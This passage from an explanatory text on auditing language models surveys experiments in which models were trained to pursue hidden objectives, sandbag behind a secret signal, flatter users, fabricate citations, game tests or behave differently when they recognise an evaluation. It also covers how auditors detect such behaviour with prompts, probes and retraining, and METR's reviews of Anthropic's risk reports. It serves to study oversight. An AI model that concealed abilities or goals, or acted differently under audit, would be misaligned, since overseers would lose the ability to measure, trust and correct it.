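Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and they assumed that the test prompts and the later ones came from the same distribution. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the elicitation probabilities measured in the test come from the wrong distribution, and the whole line fitted to them may be too low. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could track the highest elicitation probability during deployment, where the prompts come from real users, and update the forecast as they go. There would still be no warning of an abrupt trigger before it first appeared.

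## Tests on models with planted dispositions

Testers who find nothing wrong with an ordinary model can't tell whether they missed something, because nobody knows the model's true dispositions. Researchers can get round this by training a disposition into a model, asking people who don't know what it is to look for it, and scoring their answers.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the systems that grade its replies, even when the graders were mistaken, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then audited the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams detected it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and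 read its replies.

This suggests that internal access helps, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access.

The successful teams also had the weights and the training data, so we can't tell which helped more. Weights let a team examine the mechanism, while training data narrow the model class before any testing because they show what the model could have learned. For instance, a team that found many documents about graders' mistakes would know which inputs to try first.

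### An audit that can be repeated

People can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. The behaviours included flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the copies learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from fictional documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each copy not to confess, by either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

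The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and write the target's system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. It made 16 attempts on each target with each set of tools, or 896 per set.

Three of the tools allowed inputs that ordinary chat does not:

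- Prefilling: the investigator writes the beginning of the target's reply.
- User sampling: the target writes the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion: the target continues a piece of text that isn't part of a conversation.

In some runs the investigator used one of these tools unaided. In others, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for it.

| Tools besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
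|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| One of the three tools, unaided | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |

The ability to send unusual inputs raised the success rate only when the inputs were also varied, as we would expect from the results on persistent excitation. But variety may not explain the whole increase. The 25,000-token limit didn't count the tools' output, so investigators with a helper probably saw more of the target's behaviour. Investigators without a helper often neglected their tool, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never used it.

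One planted behaviour had a clear trigger, the user's employer. The target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, so the tester had to vary the employer to find the behaviour. Randomly chosen messages would probably miss the trigger because they would seldom mention working at Anthropic.

With user sampling and a helper, the investigator identified this behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one target and 14 of 16 on another. When these targets wrote users' messages, the users often claimed to work at Anthropic, because such users had appeared in the targets' training. The investigator then compared how the targets treated people from different AI companies. The bounds on random testing don't apply to this search, because the targets' own outputs contained information about what triggered the behaviour.

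### What the internal tools added

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools that read or alter the target's activations, the numbers its layers compute. With the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on targets that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on targets that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for the document-trained targets and 3.8 for the conversation-trained ones.

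The investigator sometimes learned what to vary from the model's internals. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, it succeeded in 8. The autoencoder picked out features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with prefilling, and in 15 with text completion with a helper, so varying the prompts could also find the input that triggered the behaviour, without access to the model's internals.

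The investigator sometimes failed even when it had the right evidence. Another target wrote programs that passed only the known test cases, and the autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A different tool shifted the targets' activations in a direction associated with honesty. The altered targets often confessed to misconduct they weren't disposed to, and the investigator pursued these false confessions. Its success rate with this tool was only 22.3 per cent.

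The benchmark is easier than a real audit. It counts an audit as a success if one of ten guesses is correct, and every model has a planted behaviour, so the scores don't measure false alarms. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden disposition, and an audit flags 58 per cent of those models and 10 per cent of the rest. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged models would then have a hidden disposition.

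### Models that hide an ability

Researchers at AISI and their collaborators measured false alarms in an experiment described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, and a second team had to decide which were hiding abilities. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, performed worse than they could unless the input contained a secret signal. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three models were harmless: Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages, and Yew was a copy of a small open model with extra layers that changed nothing.

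The auditors, a team of three or four people, had the models' weights. They spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining activations. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows how probable they thought it was that each model was hiding an ability:

| Model | Truth | Before training access | After training access |
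|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | hides many abilities | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | hides hacking ability | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | harmless | 95% | 95% |

At first the auditors were right only about Oak. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". After they gained training access, they were right about Cedar and Maple but wrong about Oak. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their estimates, because the rules required an estimate of at least 90 per cent for a model that was hiding abilities and at most 50 per cent for a harmless one.

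Cedar imitated a weaker model closely enough that the auditors found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. This is close to the exact imitation in Mahran's theorem, which no behavioural test can detect.

The auditors misjudged Yew for a different reason. Yew was a copy of the harmless model they had for comparison, so the two were observationally equivalent, and nothing in Yew's behaviour could justify suspecting it more than the original. But the auditors expected all five models to be more capable than the comparison model, so when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, they took this as a sign of concealment. More transcripts would not have corrected that assumption. The rules also barred the auditors from trying to identify the original model behind each of the five.

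Internal evidence did point to Cedar. The auditors used probes, simple formulas that calculate a score for deception from a model's activations. Cedar scored high on many tasks, more consistently than any other model. But double negatives also raised the scores, and the probe for Oak didn't work, so the auditors gave the probes little weight.

The game was also much harder than an earlier trial with simpler models. In 40 person-hours, the auditors caught one of the two models that were hiding abilities, had moderate suspicions about the other, and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a general detection rate from ten models and a single team of auditors across both games.

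### Why training revealed what outputs did not

Training revealed that Cedar had been performing below its ability. For each task, the auditors trained Cedar repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model and measured the change in its score. The scores rose sharply, especially on the tasks where Cedar had been performing furthest below its ability.

Training can distinguish agents that can't be told apart by testing their outputs. For example, the two dosing agents gave the same doses until a step of training. Similarly, training on one example will usually teach little to a model that lacks an ability, but it may lead a model that has been hiding the ability to start using it.

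To draw this conclusion, the tester must know how much a harmless model would improve from the same training. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe because their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves from the example game.

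The auditors ran out of time before they could train Oak on hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues did this afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points. This result would probably have exposed Oak, but it would also have overstated how much ability Oak was hiding, since the secret signal raised the score by only 13 points. Training on other kinds of task didn't reveal the hidden ability, so testers need some idea of which ability to look for.

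Concealment is easier to remove than to detect. A single training example removed it from both Cedar and Oak, but harmless models also improved with training, so improvement was not a reliable sign of concealment. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers train models on the relevant tasks before measuring their abilities. This gives a better estimate whether or not a model was concealing anything.

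### Planted dispositions and natural ones

Planted dispositions may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding by Julian Minder and colleagues that narrow training changes a small part of a model's internal representations, in ways that people can interpret. A disposition that developed gradually from varied data might not leave such a compact trace. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model that responds to a secret signal may be easier to retrain than one that hides its abilities because of a goal. Auditors in these experiments also have a large advantage because they know that a disposition has been planted.

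In other ways, planted dispositions may be harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training. The team that made Cedar was trying to defeat the auditors, which developers do not try to do in ordinary training. The team also trained the concealment in directly, so Cedar did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that developed such a strategy by itself might write down its plans, though it might also adapt when it detected an audit.

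AuditBench gives some idea of how much the method of planting matters. It planted the same 14 behaviours in different groups of models. Averaged over all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2 per cent of the time on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. Nobody knows how hard dispositions from ordinary training are to find compared with these, so we can't use these rates to predict how often an audit of an ordinary model would succeed. If an audit misses a planted disposition, we know that it can miss dispositions of that kind, but an audit that finds one may still miss those that arise in other ways.

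### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies have to assess models whose dispositions nobody knows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also argues that severe misalignment (harmful goals or tendencies that the developers didn't intend) is very unlikely to be both unknown and pervasive. Anthropic considers the expected harm low if such misalignment appears only in some contexts, such as when a trigger is present.

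Four arguments support the claim about pervasive misalignment. Two concern earlier models and Anthropic's alignment assessment, and support the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely". The other two concern training, including experience with adversarially designed training processes, and support the conclusion that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't fail for the same reason. If two checks each miss a problem 30 per cent of the time and fail independently, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time. If they fail in the same cases because the model recognises a test, both will miss it 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

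METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

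Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

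Jurkovic and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends mostly on an upper limit on what the models can do. Behavioural tests can establish such a limit only if the models aren't hiding abilities. Cedar's ordinary test scores, for example, would have put the limit too low. Training models on the relevant tasks makes this mistake less likely. Even a correct limit applies only to the models under review, so the argument weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

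In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with the report about how sensitive its alignment assessment was, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment. Developers can measure that sensitivity by running the same assessment on models with planted problems and counting how many it finds. But the AuditBench results show that the measured sensitivity would depend heavily on how the developers planted the problems.

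Ajeya Cotra doubts that the field is ready to verify such claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them.

### Do auditors need internal access?

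In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs. With access to the model's weights, they can search for failures more effectively, study how it works internally and retrain it. With access to its training data, documentation and internal test results, they can also trace problems to their causes.

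Later experiments support parts of this argument. In the audit by Marks and colleagues, the one team without internal access was the only team that failed. In the AISI game, probes pointed to Cedar when its transcripts did not, and training exposed it.

AuditBench is the best evidence on the other side, because its three most successful tools used only inputs and outputs. They still required more access than an ordinary chatbot user has, since many services don't let users write the start of the model's reply or get completions of raw text. The investigator was a small model that often failed to use good evidence, so a more capable one might benefit more from internal tools.

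Both sets of results fit the claim that auditors gain from any access that lets them run an informative experiment they couldn't run before. This claim is narrower than the one Casper and colleagues made. In AuditBench, the new experiment was often a new kind of prompt. With Cedar, it was further training, which a company can offer through an interface without handing over the weights.

Mahran proves that a probe can't show that a model lacks a distinction if the probe merges the internal states that represent it. For example, if honest and deceptive answers both get a probe score of 0.2, the score can't separate them, even if the model's activations do. A high score is also hard to interpret without knowing what else raises it, as the double negatives showed.

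Another technique adds noise inside a model, in the hope that this disrupts concealment more than ability. Mahran predicts that adding noise to the weights will make a concealing model go back to its unconcealed replies. When Taylor and colleagues added noise to activations after the game, the results were more ambiguous than they had hoped. They judged that with great effort the method might work almost as well as training on a single example, but with false positives.

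Access to a company's internal evidence doesn't always settle the matter either. In November, METR published two assessments of the use of AI to speed up AI research, both based on extensive non-public data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even the people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several plausible ways.
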